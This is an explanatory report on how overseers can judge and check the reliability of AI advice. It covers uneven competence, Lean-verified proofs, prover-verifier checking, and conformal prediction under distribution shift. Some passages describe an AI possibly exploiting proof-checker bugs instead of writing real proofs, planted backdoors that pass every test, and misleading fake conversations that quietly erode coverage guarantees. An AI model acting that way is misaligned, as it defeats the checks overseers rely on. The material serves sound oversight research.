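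Someone who takes a system's advice needs to know how often its ordinary answers are right in the setup they will use. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to count a run as a success if it failed only for a spurious reason. That makes sense for assessing risk, because a determined user would fix the problem. But a nurse still gets a bad answer if the software cuts their question short. People who rely on advice may also need higher reliability than METR reports. It gives the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, but not 99%, because an accurate 99% figure would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

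Elicitation can still help the clinic if the clinic builds the improvements into the system its staff use. It could try different prompts, examples and tools on one batch of marked questions, choose the best combination, and then measure its accuracy on a fresh batch, since the best score on the first batch may be partly luck. If the clinic's software gives nurses the model's first answer, the clinic should mark only first answers. If the software generates ten answers and picks the most common one, the clinic should mark that one, even when one of the others was right.

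## Checking the answer instead of predicting competence

Thresholds, ability profiles and elicited scores give the overseer a success rate for a class of questions. Sceptics argue that competence is too irregular for this rate to help much in predicting whether the next answer will be right. Systems fail on questions that look easy, each new release changes which ones, and no method can guarantee accuracy on every individual question without further assumptions. Checking the answer itself avoids these problems. If a nurse can look up a drug's maximum dose in a reference book, the nurse has much less need to know how often the model is right about similar drugs. The sceptics would therefore put less effort into predicting competence and more into making answers easy to check.

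### Evidence that the boundary is irregular

The best-known evidence comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks involved in designing and launching a new shoe. Those who had the April 2023 version of GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it, and graders scored their work about 32% higher.

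The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task to be about as complex as the first set. The right answer depended on details in the interview notes, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and among those who also received training in how to prompt it, only 60% did. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored the recommendations for clarity and coherence. Consultants who used GPT-4 scored higher even when they chose the wrong brand.

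The researchers picked the brand task because GPT-4 struggled with it in pretests. The result therefore shows what can happen when people rely on a system beyond its competence, but not how often ordinary work falls outside that competence.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for a level of difficulty low enough for models to answer reliably. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. They rated each question by how likely people thought an average person was to get it wrong. The models made more mistakes on harder questions, but they also failed on some of the easiest. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain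 on easy ones. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

Both studies are now dated, since GPT-4 was the strongest model in either. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also collected dozens of similar failures by slightly later models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hand-picked examples can't show how common such failures were. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the next model may be able to do a task that current models can't.

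Newer models are still uneven, at least on harder work. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), GPT-5.5 answered 61% of the mathematics questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, but only 27% of the physics questions. An overseer relying on its overall score of 46% would have underestimated it in mathematics and overestimated it in physics. The physics questions may have been harder, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 fails at easy physics. Claude Opus 5 was dependable on some of Li, Ko and colleagues' office tasks but not on others.

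### How fast a user can learn where a system works

An irregular boundary would matter less if users could learn it quickly. Gans, whose bridge showed how uneven reliability affects a user who can't see it, also modelled a user who tries to map it. For each kind of task, the user has an estimate of the system's error and a variance that measures how unsure the user is of that estimate. Each test compares an answer with the truth. This gives a noisy reading of the error on one task and some information about similar tasks. The user always tests next where the variance is highest. After *t* tests, the highest variance left anywhere on the map, *m*ₜ, satisfies

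*m*ₜ ≤ 4*σ*²*γ*ₜ/(*t* − *t*₀),

where *σ*² is the variance of the noise in each test, *t*₀ is the number of tests needed to bring the highest variance down to *σ*², and *γ*ₜ is the most information that *t* tests could give about the map.

How fast this bound falls depends on how many features, *d*, it takes to describe a task, and on how abruptly reliability changes between similar tasks. In one standard model where reliability changes abruptly, *γ*ₜ grows roughly as *t* to the power *d*/(*d* + 1). Halving the bound then takes about 2^(*d* + 1) times as many tests, which is 4 times as many with one feature, 64 with five and 2,048 with ten. A clinic that asks about doses in a fixed format might need only a few features and could learn quickly, while someone who asks for advice on anything at all would probably learn very slowly.

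This result puts an upper limit on the uncertainty left after a given number of well-chosen tests, so it guarantees a minimum rate of progress. Gans calls it a speed limit, but it doesn't prove that learning must be slow, and a user with better prior information might learn faster.

Real users may also learn more slowly than this, because they can't always risk testing a system where it is likely to fail. Gans describes how this can trap them. If users get feedback only on tasks they already give to the system, and those tasks reveal nothing about very different ones, they won't find out when a new release improves on the tasks they avoid. The model also depends on users being able to find out whether each answer was right, so even someone who prefers to map competence has to check some answers first.

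### When a check is cheaper than the answer

Checking works best when it takes less skill than answering. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If the check is perfect and takes little effort, even a system that is right once in a hundred tries can be useful, because the overseer can discard the other 99 answers.

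If the check is imperfect, the system's competence still matters. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, 900 right answers and 5 wrong ones would pass out of every 1,000, so about 0.6% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the system is right 10% of the time, 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones would pass, so about 31% would be wrong. An overseer can ignore the system's competence only if the check almost never passes a wrong answer.

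Formal proof comes closest to this ideal. The author writes a mathematical argument in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules. Langley explains in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is right, in principle it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. Writing these proofs used to take a lot of work. Langley cites the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the software. Language models can now do much of this work, and the computer's check is just as reliable when the model is bad at it.

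### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that every zero of the function has a real part of 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with no paper, only code for Lean to check.

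The code ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct after four checks:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
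2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid according to several separate proof checkers.

None of these checks requires an opinion about Claude's ability in number theory. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis. That statement is only a few lines long, and people had written it before the proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. A reader who knows neither Lean nor number theory has to trust the experts about those few lines, rather than about 17 million.

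Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate set of machine checks also found no errors. Rubinstein is also writing a guide to the argument for mathematicians. Two days after the release, the draft of the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it didn't prove.

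Checking the statement matters in practice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that readers should run tests like these before trusting AI-written Lean code. It discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems with such code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main result.

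The checker can also have faults. Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check each proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in the kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner hasn't seen one do this without being asked. Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used it to check the Riemann proof.

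### Using one model to check another

Most answers don't come with a formal proof, but another model can question them. Sedoc and colleagues tested a method in which one model, the prover, defends an answer to a multiple-choice question and another, the verifier, looks for flaws.

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five short claims that someone could check separately.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
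3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. The exchange ends after at most 12 decisions by the verifier.
4. The system gives the answer only if the verifier has accepted it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise it abstains or refers the question elsewhere.

The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each round of checking, regardless of earlier rounds, its chance of passing ten rounds is at most about 0.1%. This guarantee doesn't hold for language models, because a verifier that lacks the relevant fact may miss the same error in every round.

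The researchers tested the method on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The table compares the method with asking Sonnet the same question eight times and accepting only unanimous answers. The strict verifier had to make at least one challenge before it could accept an answer.

| Method | Answer rate | Accepted answers that were right | Model calls per question |
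|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 77% | 84.2% | about 3 |
| Strict verifier | 65% | 89.9% | about 6 |
| Eight unanimous answers | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Strict verifier and unanimity | 54% | 96.3% | about 14 |

With the ordinary verifier, 76.8% of all the prover's answers were right, so abstaining on 23% of the questions raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Requiring unanimity gave a higher answer rate and higher accuracy than the strict verifier, but took slightly more computation. The verifier may be most useful for catching errors that repeated sampling misses. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all eight times on 12 questions, and the strict verifier did not accept its answer on 8 of them. The strict verifier also withheld answers to 27 questions on which the unanimous answer was right.

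The results depend heavily on the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, the weakest pair did worse than random selection.

| Prover and verifier | Answer rate | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

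An overseer who trusted Haiku's approval would have chosen the less accurate answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate at all. Even the strongest pair had this problem in engineering, though there were only 25 engineering questions. In that subject, 31% of accepted answers were right, compared with 56% of the others.

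The subject of a question doesn't reliably show whether a verifier can check the answer. On GPQA physics questions, a smaller Gemini model verified Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, and every answer it accepted was right. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified GPT-5.5's answers, and only a third of those it accepted were right.

Sedoc and colleagues argue that an overseer can tell when the method can't be trusted, because the accuracy gap between accepted and other answers disappears. They say this signal doesn't require known answers, but measuring the gap means knowing which answers were right. An overseer therefore needs a calibration set to find out where the verifier is competent, just as for the original system.

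### Advice that has no quick check

A verifier can often catch faulty reasoning without knowing the subject. If the clinic's model calculates a dose of 15 mg per kilogram for a 20 kg child as 360 mg, anyone who can multiply will find the mistake. But if the model takes the 15 mg from outdated guidance, the dose may be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. Finding that error takes a current reference book or a pharmacist. A second model trained on the same outdated guidance may well approve the dose.

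Much of the advice people want is even harder to check. A government that asks whether a tax change will raise employment may have to wait years for the outcome, and even then it won't know what would have happened without it. A doctor can sometimes confirm a diagnosis with a test, but may have to start treatment before the result arrives. The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment could have checked GPT-4's recommendation only by going through the spreadsheet and the interviews, which was most of the original task. They were trained for such work and had a financial incentive to do it well, but many still submitted the wrong answer.

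The 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues also found that people often overlooked models' errors on difficult questions. Co-author Wout Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision isn't the solution. This weakens the case for replacing prediction with checking, because the same evidence that makes competence look hard to map also suggests that people are poor checkers.

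### Choosing which answers to check

Those who favour mapping competence reply that checking everything is expensive, and that even a rough map helps an overseer decide where to check. Suppose a check costs *k*, a wrong answer costs *C*, and the check catches a share *s* of wrong answers. Ignoring the cost of finding a better answer, a check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above

*k*/(*sC*).

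With *k* = 2, *C* = 100 and *s* = 80%, the overseer should check answers that have more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, the system got 2% of 800 routine questions and 40% of 200 unusual ones wrong, so the overseer should check only the unusual answers. This would catch about 64 of the 96 errors, while the same number of checks on randomly chosen answers would catch about 15. Checking the routine answers as well would catch about 13 more errors, saving about 1,280 but costing 1,600.

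Gans reaches a similar conclusion about paying for a system to reason longer. A user who knows the expected error on each task should accept the quick answer when that error is low, pay for more reasoning when it is higher, and abstain when even the improved answer would be too unreliable. The same rule applies to any check that reduces errors without eliminating them.

The sceptics can answer that this saving depends on the map being right. If the system starts to fail on questions the overseer has classed as routine, nobody will check those answers. To catch such failures, the overseer can also check a small random sample of routine answers. If a sample of 100 contained 10 errors, the true error rate would almost certainly be well above 2%, and the overseer would know to check more routine answers.

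## Whether measured reliability carries over to new kinds of question

Certified thresholds, prediction sets, assessors and AI verifiers all get their error rates from questions that someone has already marked. Researchers disagree about how well those rates predict errors on new kinds of question. Some think reliability is a fairly stable property of a system, so that an overseer who tests widely and corrects for the change in questions can still use the measured rate. Others think an error rate measured on one kind of question is evidence about that kind only. Results so far are mixed. Zhou and colleagues' assessor still had an AUROC of 0.75 on benchmarks it was not trained on. But the confidence of the models that Yax and colleagues trained tracked accuracy less well the further the questions were from the training examples. Novelty scores also often fail to detect that the questions have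 changed.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose the clinic's patients start taking a new class of drugs, and nurses ask the model whether each one needs a lower dose in kidney disease. The model's answer is always yes, because the older drugs it has learned about leave the body through the kidneys. Its answers are all correct if the new drugs do too, but all wrong if they leave through the liver.

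The clinic's marked questions are about older drugs, so they are the same in both worlds, as are the new questions, the model's answers, its confidence and its internal activity. A method for estimating the model's accuracy on the new drugs can use only this material, so it must give the same estimate in both worlds. The true accuracy is 100% in one world and 0% in the other, so any estimate is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds.

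Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version. Let *P*(*x*) be how often each new question *x* comes up. Suppose the overseer knows this exactly and has unlimited marked questions of the old kind, but the evidence still allows two accounts of the new answers. One account gives "yes" a probability *p*(*x*) of being the right answer to question *x*, and the other gives it *q*(*x*). Now take a system that answers "no" wherever *p* is higher than *q*, and "yes" wherever *p* is lower. Its error rate is higher under *p* than under *q* by

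Σ *P*(*x*) |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|, summing over the new questions.

Two accounts of how likely each answer is to be right may both fit the evidence and assumptions. If they differ on any question that comes up, some system's accuracy will be different under each account. An overseer can therefore be sure of measuring any system's accuracy only if the evidence and assumptions together determine how likely each answer is to be right. Anyone who knew this could also build the best possible system. Shai Ben-David, Ruth Urner and others had already proved related limits on learning a good predictor from the same evidence and assumptions.

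Looking inside the model doesn't get around the argument, because the model is the same in both worlds. Inspection can help with a related problem, in which the world is fixed and the models differ. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, consider two models that behave identically in every test, and so have the same measured accuracy, calibration and coverage, although one also responds to a feature that never appears in the tests. When the feature starts to appear, that model can be less accurate than the other by any margin up to 50 points. An overseer who can read the models' weights could find the difference, but not one who can only use the models through a commercial service. The theorem proves only that such pairs exist. Ordinary models may not contain anything so extreme, though a deliberately planted backdoor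 works this way.

The two-worlds argument allows any pattern of right answers, including patterns that no pharmacologist would find plausible. A chemist who knows the structure of the new drugs may be able to say how they leave the body, which would rule out one of the two worlds. Reliability may well carry over, but the marked questions alone aren't grounds for thinking so. Those grounds have to come from knowledge of the subject or from how earlier changes turned out.

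### When a warning flag meets harder questions

A signal can become much less useful when the model makes more mistakes, even if the signal detects them as well as before. Suppose the clinic's software flags suspicious answers, and in tests it flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 810 of the 900 right ones and 20 of the 100 wrong ones go unflagged, so 2.4% of unflagged answers are wrong. If the flagging rates stay the same on harder questions, where the model is right only 60% of the time, 540 right answers and 80 wrong ones go unflagged, so 12.9% of unflagged answers are wrong. A nurse who trusts unflagged answers then faces an error rate more than five times as high.

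The clinic would at least notice a change, because the share of flagged answers would rise from 17% to 38%. If the flag still went off on the same percentage of right answers and the same percentage of wrong ones, the clinic could calculate the new accuracy, since only an accuracy of 60% would produce that many flags. But the share would also rise to 38% if accuracy stayed at 90% and unfamiliar wording set off the flag on a third of the right answers.

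| Questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | All answers flagged | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 2.4% |
| Harder | 60% | 80% | 10% | 38% | 12.9% |
| Unfamiliar wording | 90% | 80% | 33% | 38% | 3.2% |

An overseer can tell the last two cases apart by checking some of the new answers, but not by counting flags. A pharmacist who checked 100 unflagged answers would expect to find about 13 errors if the questions were harder and about 3 if only the wording was unfamiliar.

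When nobody can mark new answers, an overseer has to assume that one of these explanations is right. Garg and colleagues propose a method that makes such an assumption. If a system got 90% of the old questions right, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of the old answers exceeded, say 0.6. It then predicts that accuracy on the new questions will equal the share of new answers with confidence above 0.6. On a range of image and text datasets, with changes such as blurred pictures and new subgroups, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. This is good evidence for the view that reliability carries over, because it suggests that changes in practice are often much less damaging than the worst case. However, Garg and colleagues also prove that the method must fail on some changes, and it doesn't warn the overseer which ones.

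A model's confidence tends to become less trustworthy when the data change. The standard early reference is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). Garg and colleagues cite it to explain why methods that depend on calibrated confidence do badly after a shift. They say that networks calibrated on old data are seldom calibrated on new data.

### Reweighting the marked questions

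If the mix of questions has changed but nothing else has, the overseer can correct the old error rate by weighting each marked question. The weight is the new share of that kind of question divided by its old share. In the earlier example of 800 routine and 200 unusual questions, if the unusual ones rise from a fifth of the total to a half, each one gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each routine question gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 16 routine errors then count as 10 and the 80 unusual ones as 200, so the corrected error rate is 210 out of 1,000, or 21%.

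*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) applied the same weights to prediction sets. The cut-off is then the score below which 90% of the weight lies, instead of 90% of the questions. The new question's own weight also counts, as if its score were infinitely high. If the new question is of a kind that was very rare in the calibration set, that weight can exceed a tenth of the total. The set then includes every option, so it is valid but uninformative to the overseer. With 1,000 calibration questions whose weights average 1, this happens when the new question's weight is above about 111.

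Reweighting rests on two assumptions. First, the marked questions must include some of every new kind, because reweighting can't make up for a kind with no marked answers. Second, each possible answer to a given question must be as likely to be right as it was before. The second assumption can fail in ways that can't be detected from the questions alone, as a variation on an example from Garg and colleagues shows.

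Suppose another of the clinic's models reads patients' messages and reports a drug reaction whenever a message mentions a rash. In a test, 500 messages came from patients with a reaction, and 400 of those mentioned a rash. The other 500 came from patients without a reaction, and 50 of those mentioned a rash. The model was right on 850 of the 1,000. A month later, the share of messages that mention a rash has risen from 45% to 66%. If a rash is still as likely as before to mean a reaction, the model's accuracy is now 86.5%. If instead reactions have become more common, while patients with and without them write as they did before, its accuracy is 82%. The messages are the same in both cases, but each case needs a different correction.

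Language models add a practical difficulty, because written questions vary too much for anyone to count how much commoner each has become. Lin and colleagues therefore convert each question into 384 numbers that summarise its meaning, and train a classifier to tell the marked questions from a batch of new, unmarked ones. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives a marked question a 75% chance of being new, questions like it are about 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as common as before, so its weight is 3. To stop the sets from swelling to include everything, they replace the new question's own weight with the largest weight among the marked questions. In return they give up the exact guarantee. Coverage is at least

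1 − α − E[Σ π*ᵢ* *dᵢ*],

where α is the tolerated miss rate, π*ᵢ* is marked question *i*'s share of the total weight, and *dᵢ* measures how far the pattern of scores would change if question *i* and the new question swapped places. The guarantee is therefore nearly intact if questions with similar meanings get similar scores, even when the subjects look very different. But calculating *dᵢ* requires the new answers, so the overseer has to take its size on trust. It would be large if the model were unusually overconfident about the new subject, which is the case an overseer would most like to catch.

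Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The target was 90% coverage. With ordinary prediction sets, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half. Reweighting raised the median coverage of all 16 models and made the sets only modestly larger. It helped most where the ordinary sets had missed the most right answers, so it did more than enlarge every set. Even with reweighting, coverage on some pairs was below 90%. The method also needs a batch of new questions in advance, so a nurse with a single unusual question can't use it.

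### Correcting from feedback and practising on other changes

An overseer who learns the right answer soon after each question needs no theory of how the questions are changing. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the tolerated miss rate after every question by the rule

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − *mₜ*),

where α is the target, *mₜ* is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 10% target and γ at 0.05, each miss lowers the tolerated rate by 4.5 points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by half a point. The steps balance when one set in ten misses.

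The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the steps. If the tolerated rate falls to zero or below, the set includes every option and can't miss, so the rate goes back up. If it rises to 1 or above, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate comes back down. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits the sum of the steps. If the rate starts at 10%, the average miss rate over *T* questions is within (0.9 + γ)/(γ*T*) of the target, or 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 questions. This holds however the questions change, even if an opponent picks them.

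This remarkable guarantee is less useful than it sounds. A method that alternated between sets containing every possible answer and empty sets, in the right proportion, would also satisfy it. The correction also comes only after the misses. Above all, someone has to supply the right answers, and an overseer who could get them promptly for every question would have less need of the system. This approach therefore suits forecasts of tomorrow's demand for a drug, which can soon be checked, much better than advice on a rare disease.

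A developer can instead practise on past changes in the kinds of question asked. Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a separate model to predict a question-answering system's errors. It did better on unfamiliar questions if its training included some other unfamiliar questions, even from a different source. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, took a similar approach with small language models that choose from a list of options. They trained an error predictor and certified its threshold partly on two datasets that stood in for future changes, then tested it on ten others. The ten included new subjects, changes in how often each answer was right, and lists with the right option removed.

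The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. With the error predictor, the error rate exceeded that target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 5 to 15 tests with a threshold on the model's highest probability, certified in the same way, and in 9 to 14 when only one-answer prediction sets were accepted. Since the certificates had 90% confidence, roughly 3 failures in 27 would be unsurprising even if the questions had not changed. Practice seems to have restored most of the reliability lost when the questions changed, at least for changes of this sort.

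An earlier version of the predictor also used a question's distance from familiar data. Trained on only two changes in the type of question, it learned that answers to distant questions are likely to be wrong. This held for only some of the new tests. The exceptions included an easy set that looked unfamiliar and knowledge questions that looked familiar but led to confident mistakes. Saeed and colleagues therefore dropped distance from the score. They also say that no guarantee is possible for a change nobody has seen, and for such changes they only count how often the limit fails.

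### Failures when the questions stay the same

Coverage can fall sharply even when the questions and their right answers stay the same, because the guarantee concerns the model's scores. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed two settings that operators often adjust. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model concentrates probability on its most likely answers.

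A rule calibrated at one temperature can give different results at another. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. At a temperature of 2 these become about 38%, 29%, 21% and 12%, and at 0.5 they become about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%. If an overseer calibrates at a temperature of 2 and gets a rule that keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%, the rule keeps the third option. It drops that option if the operator then lowers the temperature to 0.5. The model still ranks the options in the same order, so a test of its accuracy would show no difference.

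Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small models with twelve combinations of settings. On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 90% when the models ran with the same settings used for calibration. When they ran with low-precision storage and a temperature of 0.5, calibrating under the other eleven combinations gave average coverage of 64%, and the worst combination gave 51%. Coverage fell less on a test of everyday reasoning, where the average was 83% and the worst combination gave 79%. Sometimes a mismatch raised coverage, and the researchers found no simple rule for predicting how much harm a given change would do.

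An overseer who knows which settings the operator might use can calibrate under each one and adopt the most permissive cut-off. This restored coverage in nearly every case but made the sets larger. It doesn't protect against a setting the overseer didn't calibrate for, and a customer of a commercial service may never learn that a setting has changed.

Hu and Su changed what the model read alongside the question but kept the settings the same. They calibrated four small open models on questions the models had answered alone. Then they showed each model the same question with a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. With a single cut-off for the four models, coverage fell from 90% to 74%, as mentioned earlier.

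Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as one system. Its overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%. For the tenth of questions on which the right answer had only just scored well enough to be in the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker wouldn't need to know the right answers to exploit this. When they applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident, coverage of those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so an overseer who watched only that figure might not react.

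Reweighting does not help here, because a question's weight is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in calibration, and since the questions are the same, every weight is 1. An overseer could try to count the conversation as part of the question, so that questions with misleading conversations become a separate kind that is more common in use than in calibration. But the attacker writes the conversations and can change them in response to any estimate, so there is no stable frequency for calculating the weights.

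Calibrating on questions with the misleading conversation attached returned overall coverage to 90% and raised coverage of the vulnerable group from 47% to 84%. It did this by enlarging the average set from 2.4 options to 3.1 out of 4. The clinic's guarantee would be valid, but a system that acted only on one-answer sets would act on under 4% of questions, compared with 45% in normal conditions, and refer the rest to the pharmacist.

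An easier precaution is to test in advance how readily a model changes its answers when pressed. Under the same pressure, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on about three-quarters of the questions and Gemma-2-9B on about a sixth. Models that changed their answers more often also tended to lose more coverage, including on other types of task. A model's accuracy and confidence when answering alone did not predict this loss well. The clinic could run such a test by adding a colleague's wrong guess to each of its marked questions, as nurses might well do by accident.

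### Questions without known answers

All these repairs need marked questions that resemble the new ones in some respect. But an overseer usually wants advice on questions whose answers nobody at hand knows, and a question can be marked only if someone knows the answer. Questions with known answers are more likely to be settled, well documented and present in the training text. Reweighting can't correct for this difference. If what matters about a question is that nobody knows its answer, there are no marked questions with that property to give more weight to.

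Questions whose answers exist but have never been published come closer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 of them from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. It got 46 right without web access. For further problems collected from the same specialists in the same way, these results suggest, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 9%.

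This is strong evidence that reliability can carry over from published problems to unpublished ones. It is weaker evidence about open questions, because contributors mostly took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it enough to give a new answer, so a method was already known to work. Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist reaches such a well-defined calculation only late in a project, after choosing what to ask. They also note that AI agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in physics, although they had solved important open problems in mathematics. A mathematician can rely on a computer-checked proof without estimating how reliable the system is on open problems, but a physicist has no such check for a proposed theory.

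The initial marking of the physics problems was also flawed. Chandra and colleagues had counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. In every one of these cases, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Two other problems left a convention unstated, so more than one answer was defensible.

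Errors like these are common in published tests too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by the model on six physics benchmarks. The model had made a real mistake in 19 cases. In 194, the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number.

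GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after physicists removed the faulty questions. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because only 116 of the 202 questions remained. Still, the 27% that Sedoc and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 on those physics questions is probably too low, and so is their estimate of how often its approved physics answers were right.

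A faulty answer key limits what an overseer can certify. If the key is wrong on 3% of the clinic's 1,000 marked questions, even a perfect model will appear to make about 30 errors. The overseer could not then certify an error rate of 1% at any confidence threshold, unless the confidence score happened to screen out the faulty questions. The overseer would therefore decline good advice, which is wasteful but fairly safe.

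The dangerous errors are those that the key and the model share. If the pharmacist's reference book and the model's training text both give an outdated maximum dose, the clinic marks the wrong dose as right. The two physics studies were poorly suited to finding such errors because the researchers mostly rechecked answers that disagreed with the key. Correcting the key on those questions can only raise the model's score. Suppose a model agrees with the key on 950 of 1,000 questions, and a review of the other 50 finds that the model was right on 40, which raises its score to 99%. If 2% of the 950 matching answers are wrong in the same way as the key, the model's true accuracy is 97.1%, and its error rate is nearly three times what the clinic believes. To find shared errors, someone has to check a random sample of the matching answers against an independent source.

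### Experiments that would settle how far reliability carries over

The most direct experiment would set a threshold using some kinds of question and count how often it fails on kinds that weren't used to set it. The strength of the evidence would depend on the number of kinds tested, not the number of questions. Lin and colleagues' 272 pairs came from only 17 subjects, so they provide far less evidence than 272 separate changes would. If a threshold kept within its error limit on all of 20 new kinds, the overseer could conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail on fewer than about 14% of kinds. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 kinds without a failure. Both figures assume that the next kind resembles a random draw from the same pool, which is the exchangeability assumption again, applied to kinds of question instead of single questions.

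Researchers could ask a system questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody soon will, such as the results of drug trials in progress, and seal its answers and its confidence in them. On the same day, they could ask it settled questions from the same fields. Once the results arrived, they could compare the two error rates at the same confidence threshold. *TheoPhysEval* comes close to this design, but its problems already had solutions, and Chandra and colleagues didn't test a confidence threshold. If the two error rates matched in many fields, the case for carrying reliability over would be much stronger. If the system was wrong several times as often on the open questions at the same confidence, overseers should treat a certificate based on settled questions as nearly worthless for open ones.

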